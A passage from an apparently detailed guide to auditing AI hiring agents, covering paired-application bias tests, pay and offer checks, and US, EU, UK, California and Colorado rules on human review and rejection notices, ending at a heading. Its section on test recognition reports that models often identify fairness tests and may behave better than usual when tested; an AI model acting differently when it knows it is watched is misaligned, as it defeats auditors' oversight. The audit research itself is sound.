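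To test interviews, the auditor can have a language model play the applicant, using a fixed list of facts about the applicant's career. The model should not be given the name the hiring agent sees, because it may change its answers to fit that name. The auditor runs several interviews for each version of the application and compares averages, such as the number of follow-up questions, how often each topic comes up and the final score. If the agent asks women more often about a gap between jobs, that is a finding even if the scores are equal.

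### Test recognition and unrealistic resumes

A model that recognises a fairness test may behave better than usual, which is a serious objection to tests that show near-identical applications side by side. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about the purpose of such a request, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. The figure was 2% for the mixed-quality sets and zero for applications shown one at a time. Those last two figures are lower bounds, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Even so, they are a good reason to submit test applications individually, at irregular times and among ordinary ones.

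An agent that can search the web may discover that an applicant's former employer doesn't exist or that the applicant has no online profile. This affects both versions of the application equally, so it won't create a false disparity, but it could hide a real one by causing the agent to reject both. The auditor should check the reasons in the log before concluding that matching rejections show equal treatment.

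Synthetic resumes are usually tidier than real ones, and Xu and colleagues found that models favour text they wrote themselves. If the model that wrote the resumes also screens them, it may pass both versions of nearly every pair. A model from a different company should write the resumes.

Replacing synthetic resumes with real ones can raise or lower a model's score. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified software engineers and counted how often they correctly declined to choose. With real resumes, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 18% to 50%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 95% to 82%. An employer that has to rely on synthetic resumes should run at least a small set of real ones through the same test, and trust the results from the real ones if the two disagree.

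## Checking the pay the agent sets and the offers it makes

Impact ratios don't show what each offer was worth, so pay needs its own checks. A hiring agent makes four pay decisions: the range in the advert, the level at which it places each successful candidate, the first offer, and how much to raise that offer if the candidate asks for more. An audit should examine each decision separately because different laws apply, and because placing a candidate at the wrong level can make an unfair offer look fair.

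### The law on each decision

| Decision | What can go wrong | Main US law |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised range | The range doesn't match what the employer will pay | State pay-range disclosure laws |
| Level | The agent places equally qualified women lower | Title VII, and the Equal Pay Act if both levels do the same work |
| First offer | The agent relies on previous pay | Equal Pay Act, Title VII, salary-history bans |
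| Response to negotiation | The agent concedes more to men | Equal Pay Act, Title VII |

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires an employer to pay men and women at the same establishment equally for work that needs equal skill, effort and responsibility and is done under similar conditions. A woman suing under the act does not have to prove intent or a pattern across a group, and one better-paid man doing the same work can be enough. The employer must then prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or "any other factor other than sex".

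The "factor other than sex" defence is difficult to use for an employer that can't explain its agent's figures, because the employer must prove the factor and "the model recommended it" doesn't identify one. Courts disagree about whether previous pay qualifies. In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that it does not, because the factor must be job-related, while the Seventh Circuit has accepted it. Courts also disagree about whether an employer can justify a man's higher pay by showing that he bargained harder.

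The Equal Pay Act covers only pay differences by sex, and only for people who take the job. A woman who turns down a low offer would probably have to use Title VII, which also covers pay differences by race, religion and national origin. Title VII allows the Equal Pay Act's defences in claims about sex-based pay differences, so a disparate impact claim is probably harder to win over women's pay than over Black employees' pay. Since 2009, each paycheck that reflects a discriminatory pay decision has restarted the time limit for a Title VII claim. An employer should therefore keep the record of an offer for as long as the person works there, and for some time afterwards.

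More than 20 states restrict questions about salary history. California's ban applies whether the employer asks "personally or through an agent", and an employer would be taking a risk by arguing that this excludes software. A model that improvises its interview questions could easily ask what someone earns now, or it could find the figure in an old application or on a website. The safest precaution is to remove past pay from everything the agent reads. Most of these laws still let an employer ask what applicants hope to earn, but applicants often base that figure on their current pay.

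Colorado, California, New York, Illinois and several other states require a pay range in job adverts. California tightened its definition for 2026, and the range must now be a good-faith estimate of what the employer reasonably expects to pay "upon hire", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). An auditor can check this by comparing the advertised range with the agent's offers. If the agent advertises $50,000 to $90,000 but never offers a new hire more than $70,000, the top of the range is hard to defend.

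### The EU directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive goes further than most American laws. The European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*, an official summary, explains that employers must tell applicants the starting pay or range in the advert or before the interview, and may not ask about their pay history. Employers must also pay men and women equally for work of equal value, so a woman can compare her pay with that of a man in a different job. Employers with at least 100 employees will have to report their gender pay gap, starting in June 2027 for the larger ones. If an employer cannot justify a gap above 5%, it must review pay jointly with employee representatives.

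Breaking the transparency rules can also make a discrimination claim harder for an employer to defend against. According to the directive's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the employer should then have to disprove discrimination even if the worker has not yet produced evidence of it, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor. An employer whose hiring agent skips the pay notice before thousands of interviews would have trouble qualifying for that exception.

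Most of the EU has not yet put the directive into national law. Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a tracker from a company that sells pay-equity software, lists Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta as the only countries to meet the deadline of 7 June 2026. The main duties in Greece began on 1 November. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* adds Spain, where a decree took effect on 19 November. Estonia and Poland have brought in only the recruitment rules, which matter most for a hiring agent. Finland's parliament has approved its laws, but they were not in force on 20 November.

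Germany has not published a bill to transpose the EU's pay transparency directive, and Sweden's government has said it does not intend to introduce one. A directive doesn't normally bind private employers until a country transposes it into national law, so an employer hiring across Europe faces different rules in each country. It would be simpler to configure the agent for the strictest rules everywhere, so that it includes pay in every advert and never asks candidates about past pay.

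### Pay set from personal data

A hiring agent could also use what it knows about an applicant to estimate the lowest offer that person would accept. A long gap in employment or a late-night application, for example, might suggest desperation. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), which would have banned individual wage offers based largely on an algorithm's analysis of surveillance data, including inferences about a worker's personal characteristics or online behaviour. Employers could still have set individual pay by seniority or by the tasks involved. The governor vetoed the bill on 2 June, although the official summary still describes it "as enacted".

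Illinois's *HB4987* (2026), a similar bill, went back to the House Rules Committee in March. A bill in the New York State Senate would stop employers from combining a wage-setting algorithm with personal or behavioural data. These bills would mainly help people whom an agent underpays because they are desperate, since desperation is not a protected trait. They matter less to applicants who can already show discrimination. Colorado's separate act on automated decision tools covers compensation, according to the Colorado General Assembly, but it regulates how employers use the tools and does not ban this kind of pay-setting.

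### What models recommend

The best-known experiments ask a model what salary a candidate should request. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. Each prompt told the model that the user was applying for a junior or senior specialist post in Denver in 2024, and asked for a single dollar figure to use as an opening request. The prompts covered five fields, including law and medicine. For a given field and seniority, they differed only in a phrase giving the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Each model answered every prompt 30 times.

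Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Salaries for women were often substantially lower than for men, but only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women, so the 27.8% figure mostly concerns ethnicity and migrant status. Sorokovikova and colleagues then built one profile from the traits with the highest average salaries and another from those with the lowest. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher salaries than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. A large gap was likely because they chose the two profiles after seeing the first results.

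In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They sent 80,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking for a target salary and a range. The requests differed only in the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four models recommended more for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and without Claude the average falls to about $2,500. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the candidate's gender, recommended salaries were $2,408 higher for men.

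These results suggest that fair screening does not guarantee fair pay. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gender gap when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview, but it recommended higher pay for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored women's resumes higher in the Japanese experiment, yet it has the largest pay gap in favour of men here.

Born and colleagues also asked the models to rank 25 negotiable terms by priority. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. An audit of base salary alone would miss an agent that offers men equity and women flexible hours.

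Other tests gave different results, so the direction of any bias evidently depends on the model and the task, as it did in resume screening. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models invent workers in 41 occupations. Where it could compare men's and women's salaries, the typical gap within an occupation was zero for three of the models and $750 for the fourth, against $7,592 in official US data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with over 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names.

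None of these experiments tested a hiring agent making offers for an employer. Salary advice from chatbots can still affect the offers, because many applicants now ask a chatbot how much to request. If the chatbot tells women to ask for less, an agent that bases its offers on applicants' requests will offer them less, even if the agent itself is unbiased. The employer can avoid this by setting the offer before the agent receives the applicant's request.

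The advertised pay range can be wrong before anyone applies. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing a non-AI job title with an AI one raised the predicted salary by 10.17%, or about $7,000 on a $70,000 job, when the job's other details stayed the same. If more men than women apply for the jobs with "AI" in the title, this creates a gender pay gap between people with the same duties. The title would not justify the gap under the Equal Pay Act, because the comparison is based on duties.

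An employer can test its own agent with paired applications, comparing dollars instead of pass rates. The auditor records the level and first offer for each version, then sends the same scripted counter-offer for both and records how much the agent changes its offer. Suppose that across 200 pairs the man's version receives $400 more on average, and the within-pair differences have a standard deviation of $3,000. The standard error is $3,000 / √200, or $212, so the gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The auditor should also run the test with the level fixed, to distinguish lower offers at the same level from lower offers caused by a lower level.

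### How controlling for level hides a pay gap

Suppose a hiring agent made 100 offers for one type of job, half to men and half to women, and set the level and salary for each.

| | Offers to men | Average | Offers to women | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | $50,000 | 30 | $49,000 | 2% |
| Level 2 | 30 | $70,000 | 20 | $68,600 | 2% |
| Both levels | 50 | $62,000 | 50 | $56,840 | 8.3% |

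The overall gap is $5,160, or 8.3% of men's average. An employer that controls for level, by comparing women only with men at the same level, would report a gap of 2%. Both figures are correct, but the second excludes the effect of the agent's choice of level. If women had received level 2 as often as men, at the salaries the agent offered women, their average would have been 0.4 × $49,000 + 0.6 × $68,600 = $60,760. So $3,920 of the gap, about three quarters, comes from the levels the agent assigned, and a report that controls for level would leave it out. The other $1,240 comes from lower offers within each level.

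The auditor should therefore test the choice of level as a separate decision. The agent placed 60% of men and 40% of women at level 2, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67 and a *z* of 2.0 in the two-proportion test.

The next step is to control for something the agent did not decide, such as years of experience. Suppose level 2 requires five years. If 30 of the men and 20 of the women have that much, the agent applied the rule, although the employer may have to justify the rule. If 30 of each have it, the agent placed ten qualified women at level 1, and moving them up would raise women's average by the missing $3,920. The years should come from the dates on the resume, not from a "relevant experience" score produced by the model, which may contain the same bias as the level.

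The choice of comparison can also determine whether a law applies. The EU directive compares pay within categories of workers who do equal work or work of equal value. If these 100 people were the whole workforce and each level were a category, both gaps would be below 5% and the employer would avoid a joint review. If work at the two levels were of equal value, they would belong in one category, and the gap would be 8.3%. Under the Equal Pay Act, a woman at level 1 who does the same work as a man at level 2 could claim the whole difference, about $21,000 a year. The employer would need to show that the jobs differ in practice, not just in title.

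The audit should use offers rather than payroll, because payroll leaves out everyone who declined. If ten of the women at level 1 turned down offers of $49,000, the average for the remaining 40 would be $58,800 and the gap would shrink to 5.2%. The figures would look better because they left out some of the worst-treated candidates, even though the agent's decisions would be no fairer.

### Whether the employer has to honour the offer

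An employer can't disown an offer just because software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows a person and an "electronic agent" to form a contract. Two electronic agents can also form one even if nobody reviews the terms, for example when an applicant sends an AI assistant to negotiate. An electronic agent in this sense is a tool, not a legal agent, so its messages count as the employer's own. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court can't reject a contract solely because such software helped form it, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

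These statutes don't turn every message into a contract. A job advert is normally an invitation to apply, and "this role usually pays about $70,000" is not an offer, but "We are pleased to offer you the position at $70,000, starting on 1 March" probably is. If the agent types $700,000 by mistake, the applicant usually can't hold the employer to it, because the figure was obviously wrong. An error of $5,000 is much harder to undo, because the applicant had no reason to notice it.

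The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The ruling is a weak precedent for hiring. The tribunal hears small claims, its decisions don't bind American courts, and it held the airline liable for carelessly misinforming the customer, not for breaking a contract made by the chatbot.

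In the United States, the larger obstacle to enforcing an offer is that most employment is at will, so either side can end it at any time. Even if an offer is binding, the employer can usually withdraw it or lower the pay for future work, though it still owes the promised rate for work already done. Some courts also let people recover losses they suffered by relying on an offer. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist resigned from one job and turned down another before his new employer withdrew its offer. Minnesota's Supreme Court let him recover those losses, even though the new job would have been at will. In most of Europe, withdrawing an offer after the applicant has accepted it is more likely to be a breach of contract.

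A promise that limits the employer's power to dismiss is riskier than a wrong salary. If an applicant asks about job security and the agent says the job is guaranteed for two years, the applicant can argue that it is no longer at will. A statement that only the formal offer letter is binding would help the employer, but less so if the same agent also writes the letter. The employer should have the agent fill in a fixed template and use software to block any unapproved term or any salary outside the approved range for the level.

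## When a person must review the decision, and what counts as review

Human review has two roles in the laws on automated decisions. If a person properly considers an application before the employer rejects it, the tool may fall outside the law, because several of these laws apply only where software makes the decision or strongly influences it. If the law applies, the rejected applicant may have a right to ask a person to reconsider. An employer might therefore need recruiters with enough time to read applications, and somebody else to reconsider rejections. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA require neither kind of review, and a discriminatory rejection is unlawful under them whether or not a person reviewed it.

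### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The restriction works as a ban, so it applies even if the applicant doesn't object. An employer may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on necessity or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, respond and contest the decision.

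None of these exceptions fits a hiring agent well. Consent has to be free, and people who need a job can hardly refuse. As an example of necessity, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. That could justify an automated first screen for a very popular job, but not letting the agent choose among the last ten candidates, whom a manager could interview in two days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting employers rely on necessity even where a person could have made the decision, which would make this exception much easier to use.

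In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed most of the gap left by the word "solely", which seemed to exempt decisions where software produces a score and a person signs the rejection. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated a figure and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that accepting the agency's argument would leave applicants with nobody to turn to, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would claim to have decided nothing.

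The same reasoning should apply to a vendor's score and a recruiter who follows it. The court did not define how strong the reliance must be, but an employer can use its own logs to gauge how much its recruiters rely on the score. If they looked at 500 applicants with scores below the threshold and advanced three, the score in practice decided the outcome. If they advanced 75, the employer has a much better argument that its recruiters made the decisions.

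The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Employers may now generally make such decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, but they must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which an applicant might well mention in a voice interview.

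A British employer can therefore let a hiring agent reject people without human review, while the same employer in France would need an exception. The British employer still has to know that it is doing this, or it will have no reason to set up the safeguards. Many employers in the ICO's study apparently did not know.

### California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law apply from 1 January 2027. They are separate from the civil rights regulations that make bias testing relevant evidence. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the privacy rules cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

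A tool counts only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision, such as whom to hire, without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who confirms rejections from a list of scores fails the second requirement. A federal test for agencies' own recruitment is similar. ExecutiveGov reports that hiring decisions are presumed to be a "high-impact" use of AI, but that an output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning.

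A California employer with a covered tool must normally let applicants opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. But, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, the employer doesn't have to do either if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. This exception makes audits unusually valuable to an employer that wants to hire without human reviewers, because it needs evidence that its agent picks capable people and doesn't discriminate. An employer whose agent had an impact ratio of 0.69 and no validation study would have a weak basis for relying on the exception.

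The word "solely" limits the exception too. An agent that rejects someone for asking for too much money is not assessing that person's ability to do the job, so the employer would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, at least for that decision.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's act on automated decision tools covers far more. It applies to employers of any size, including nonprofits, and to any tool whose output "materially influences" an employment decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but it doesn't have to replace anyone's judgement. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the act doesn't cover tools that only summarise or present information for a person to review, provided they don't generate a score, ranking or prediction that influences the outcome.

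The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that define this influence in more detail. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions and notes that the rules were not yet final in early December. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an output influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". So if a recruiter saw the score, the employer has to show that it didn't influence the decision.

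Employers can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach a separate conclusion. A decision that contradicts the output also counts as evidence against the presumption.

Rule 6.3 applies this to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it if there is evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

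Recruiters rarely keep such evidence. A recruiter who handles 300 applications in an eight-hour day spends an average of 96 seconds on each, and the employer would have to argue that this was long enough. The employer's case is stronger if the software logs which documents the recruiter opened and for how long, and the recruiter writes a short reason for the decision, citing something in the application.

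The presumption depends on the employer having reviewed the agent's output, so it does not fit a process in which nobody reviewed anything. The act should still cover a fully automated agent, because the presumption is only a way of proving material influence, and no further proof is needed when the agent's output is the decision.

The table compares how the four thresholds apply to different ways of rejecting applicants. It assumes that the Californian employer is large enough for the privacy law to apply.

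| How the employer rejects people | GDPR | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the application | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | Covered |
| A recruiter confirms low scores without reading further | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above | Covered |
| A recruiter reads the application properly and also sees the score | Outside, unless the recruiter draws strongly on the score | Outside | Outside | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
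| A recruiter records a decision before seeing the score | Outside | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |

The last arrangement is attractive only if the recruiter sees every application. If the agent has already eliminated 700 of 1,000 applicants, those 700 belong in the table's first row, no matter how carefully someone reads the other 300.

### The review a rejected applicant can request in Colorado

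If a covered tool contributed to a rejection, the applicant can ask for a person to review and reconsider it. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review. The applicant may not learn about this right until the employer explains the rejection, up to 30 days after the decision. Someone who asks on the day the explanation arrives could wait until day 75, when the job will often have gone to somebody else. The employer could hold a place open, or promise applicants whose rejections are overturned an interview for the next similar vacancy. If it does neither, the reviewer's authority to change the decision has little practical effect.

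The act requires a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's response to an October draft. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that a stricter draft from August proposed a reviewer who understood the subject, was independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and was shielded from pressure by managers. Although everyone is separate from the software that made the decision, whoever wrote the agent's instructions or set its threshold would be reviewing their own work, so an employer should choose someone else.

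Under the adopted rules, AI also "may not assist" in the review. The reviewer therefore can't ask the hiring agent to summarise the resume or explain its score, and should read the original application. It is less clear whether the reviewer may use a speech-recognition transcript of an interview, so listening to the recording is safer.

Employers have to provide this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". The August draft proposed judging this by how serious and reversible the harm was, the employer's size and capacity, and whether qualified reviewers were available. It would have presumed review to be reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. Losing one job application would seldom be that serious, so under factors like these an employer would have some room to refuse. An employer that replaced its recruiters with a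 hiring agent would have a weak argument that it lacks qualified reviewers, because it created the shortage and could hire a reviewer for a few hours a week.

Colorado cannot currently enforce any of this because of a court order issued on 27 April in xAI's lawsuit over the 2024 act. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the order, which also covers any replacement for the act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules, so its deadline is 17 December if the adoption on 19 November counts as final. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the state may not later investigate or penalise violations that occur during the hold.

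The order does not postpone the act itself or stop applicants from suing under discrimination law. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act. If the employer can fix the problem, the attorney general must first give it 60 days to do so.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

All these rules assume that a person who reviews an AI's output will disagree with it when it is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States, who chose three of five candidates to interview for jobs in 16 occupations. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was less qualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased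 (at rates based on real models) or severely biased (favouring only one race).

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose all the groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes swayed even people who thought they were poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes.

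The experiment shows that reviewers are unlikely to correct a bias between similar candidates, which is the kind usually found in tests of language models. It doesn't show that they would accept an obviously wrong rejection, because the four main candidates were equally qualified and following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, and their choices had no real consequences.

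Professionals did no better in a larger experiment for the European Commission. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) gave AI recommendations to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

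Reviewers can become less accurate when the AI they use improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 resumes with AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the weaker one. Current models are much more capable than the AI in that experiment, so reviewers are probably more tempted now to stop checking.

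Reviewers who override software can also be wrong. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. The test was not a language model, and staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire.

The most promising remedies change what the reviewer sees and when. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own answer first. Participants liked these designs least. The task was choosing ingredients for healthier meals, so the result may not carry over to resumes. Still, having recruiters record a view before seeing the score takes little effort, and in Colorado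 it may also prevent the presumption from arising.

### The argument over mandatory review

The best reason to require review is that a person can find mistakes the agent can't detect, such as words misheard because of an accent or a background check on somebody else with the same name. An applicant can explain the mistake to a person, who can check the recording or the date of birth. Without a right to review, the applicant may have to file a lawsuit to get anyone to look at the mistake.

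An obvious objection to having a person review every application is the time it takes. In the outcome audit's example, 2,000 people applied and 70 received offers. If a recruiter spent ten minutes on each application before the decision, that would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If 5% of the 1,930 people without an offer asked for a review afterwards, at half an hour each, it would take about 48 hours. Review on request takes far less time, but it helps only people who know about it and suspect a mistake, and the group that the agent treats worst may not ask for it most often.

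AFSA (2026), a trade group for lenders, objected in September that once the rules were settled, businesses could have two months or less to arrange qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and record-keeping. The rules were adopted six weeks before the act takes effect. The enforcement hold makes preparing less urgent for employers.

Colorado's presumption divided the two sides more sharply. In the October draft, it arose when a person had seen the tool's output and reached a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw objected for the Chamber that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. Crenshaw also argued that employers have less reason to conduct a real review if they remain covered after one. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, wanted the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools are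 not covered when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

The point about correlation is correct. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a recruiter who ignored it and was always right would still agree with it 90% of the time. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether someone saw the output, and disagreement has become one way to rebut it. The point about incentives is weaker, because a well-documented review can take the tool outside the act, and only the employer has the documents. However, if disagreement counts as evidence of independence, an employer might have an incentive to encourage recruiters to override a few scores just for the record, which would be unfair to anyone who lost a place as a result.

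The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group on the other side of the debate, called the draft rules a positive step but objected to provisions that employers and other users of these tools could exploit. Its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let them "continue to avoid responsibility". The concern is reasonable wherever human involvement exempts a tool from the law. The employer then has a reason to do only the minimum review that qualifies, and the applicant loses the notice and the right to appeal, even though the review may have changed nothing.

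*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people can't do what most of them expect. It also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. This seems right about a recruiter who approves a queue of scores, given the evidence from hiring. It is less convincing about an appeal, where the reviewer examines one case and has heard from the applicant. If a law can require only one of these kinds of review, it should require the appeal and rely on audits to find bias between groups.

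An employer that relies on reviewers should also test them. Suppose a panel picks 50 old applications that clearly deserved to pass, and the employer puts copies marked as rejections into the reviewers' normal queue. If the reviewers overturn ten of them, they catch about 20% of clear mistakes, although with so few cases the true figure could be from 11% to 33%. Sending the same applications to different reviewers under different names would show whether reviewers overturn rejections more often for one group than for another.

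## Telling rejected applicants what happened and why

Most American employers don't have to give a rejected applicant a reason, or even a reply. A few state laws now require more when software made or influenced the decision. A pending lawsuit could also extend a much older federal duty to many employers that buy hiring software.

### Notice before the agent is used

At this point, Colorado requires only that the employer give clear notice that it uses a covered tool and explain how to get more information. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a prominent public notice is enough if applicants will come across it, so a short statement on the application form should do.

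California's privacy rules require a longer notice, given when or before the employer collects the data. The notice must say which kinds of personal information affect the tool's output, whether that output is the only factor in the decision, and what part a person plays. It must also tell applicants that they have the right to opt out and to see information about the tool, and explain how the employer would assess someone who opts out.

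Connecticut's notice, required from October 2027, must also give the employer's contact details and describe how the tool will assess the applicant's data, according to *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The employer must separately tell applicants when they are interacting with such a tool, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Applicants may not realize that a good voice interviewer is software, so the agent should say so at the start of the call.

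An employer that hires in all three states could write one notice that meets California's standard and add the product's trade name, the data sources and a contact address. The notice should cover screening, interviewing and pay separately, because the agent uses different data for each.

### Colorado's rejection notice

Colorado is the only one of the three that requires the employer to explain a rejection without being asked. The employer must send a plain-language description of the decision within 30 days of making it, including the tool's role and the applicant's rights. If the applicant asks for more information, the employer has 15 days to answer under the adopted rules, according to Staney.

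The duty covers more than rejections. An "adverse outcome" includes a decision that imposes materially less favourable terms, so an applicant the agent offers unusually low pay may be entitled to a notice.

The August draft of the rules covered the content in much more detail. The attorney general later revised it, but it is a useful guide to what a specific explanation looks like. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the main requirements. The employer would have had to give the principal reasons, the part any human reviewers played and, if a score was the main basis for the outcome, the score. The notice would also have had to identify any inference behind a reason, along with the data supporting that inference, and tell applicants screened out for incomplete information exactly what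 was missing.

Under the same draft, an employer that couldn't explain how the tool had influenced the decision would have violated the rules. Fisher Phillips concluded that a tool would be unusable in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual result. Whatever the final wording, an employer should ask the vendor for a sample explanation before signing the contract.

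The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw objects that this statement doesn't bind the office and that nobody has defined the phrase. A notice giving reasons the employer knows are made up would be an obvious candidate.

### Seeing and correcting the data

A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for the personal data the tool used and correct any factual errors in it. Opinions, predictions and scores can't be corrected, so the applicant can fix a wrong employment date but can't demand a change to the score the agent calculated from it. Rescoring the application after a correction is sensible, since correcting the date does the applicant little good if the rejection stands.

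California gives applicants the right to access information about the tool's purpose, how it processed their information, its specific output, and how the employer used that output. Under a state exception, employers whose hiring tools work without discriminating don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, but they must still provide this access.

European law requires fuller explanations. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the company must normally provide within a month. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure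 and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The credit company had also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A vendor therefore can't withhold its scoring method from them just by calling it confidential. For an employer, the court's suggestion about different data is the most useful part of the ruling, because the employer can follow it without publishing the model.

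### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

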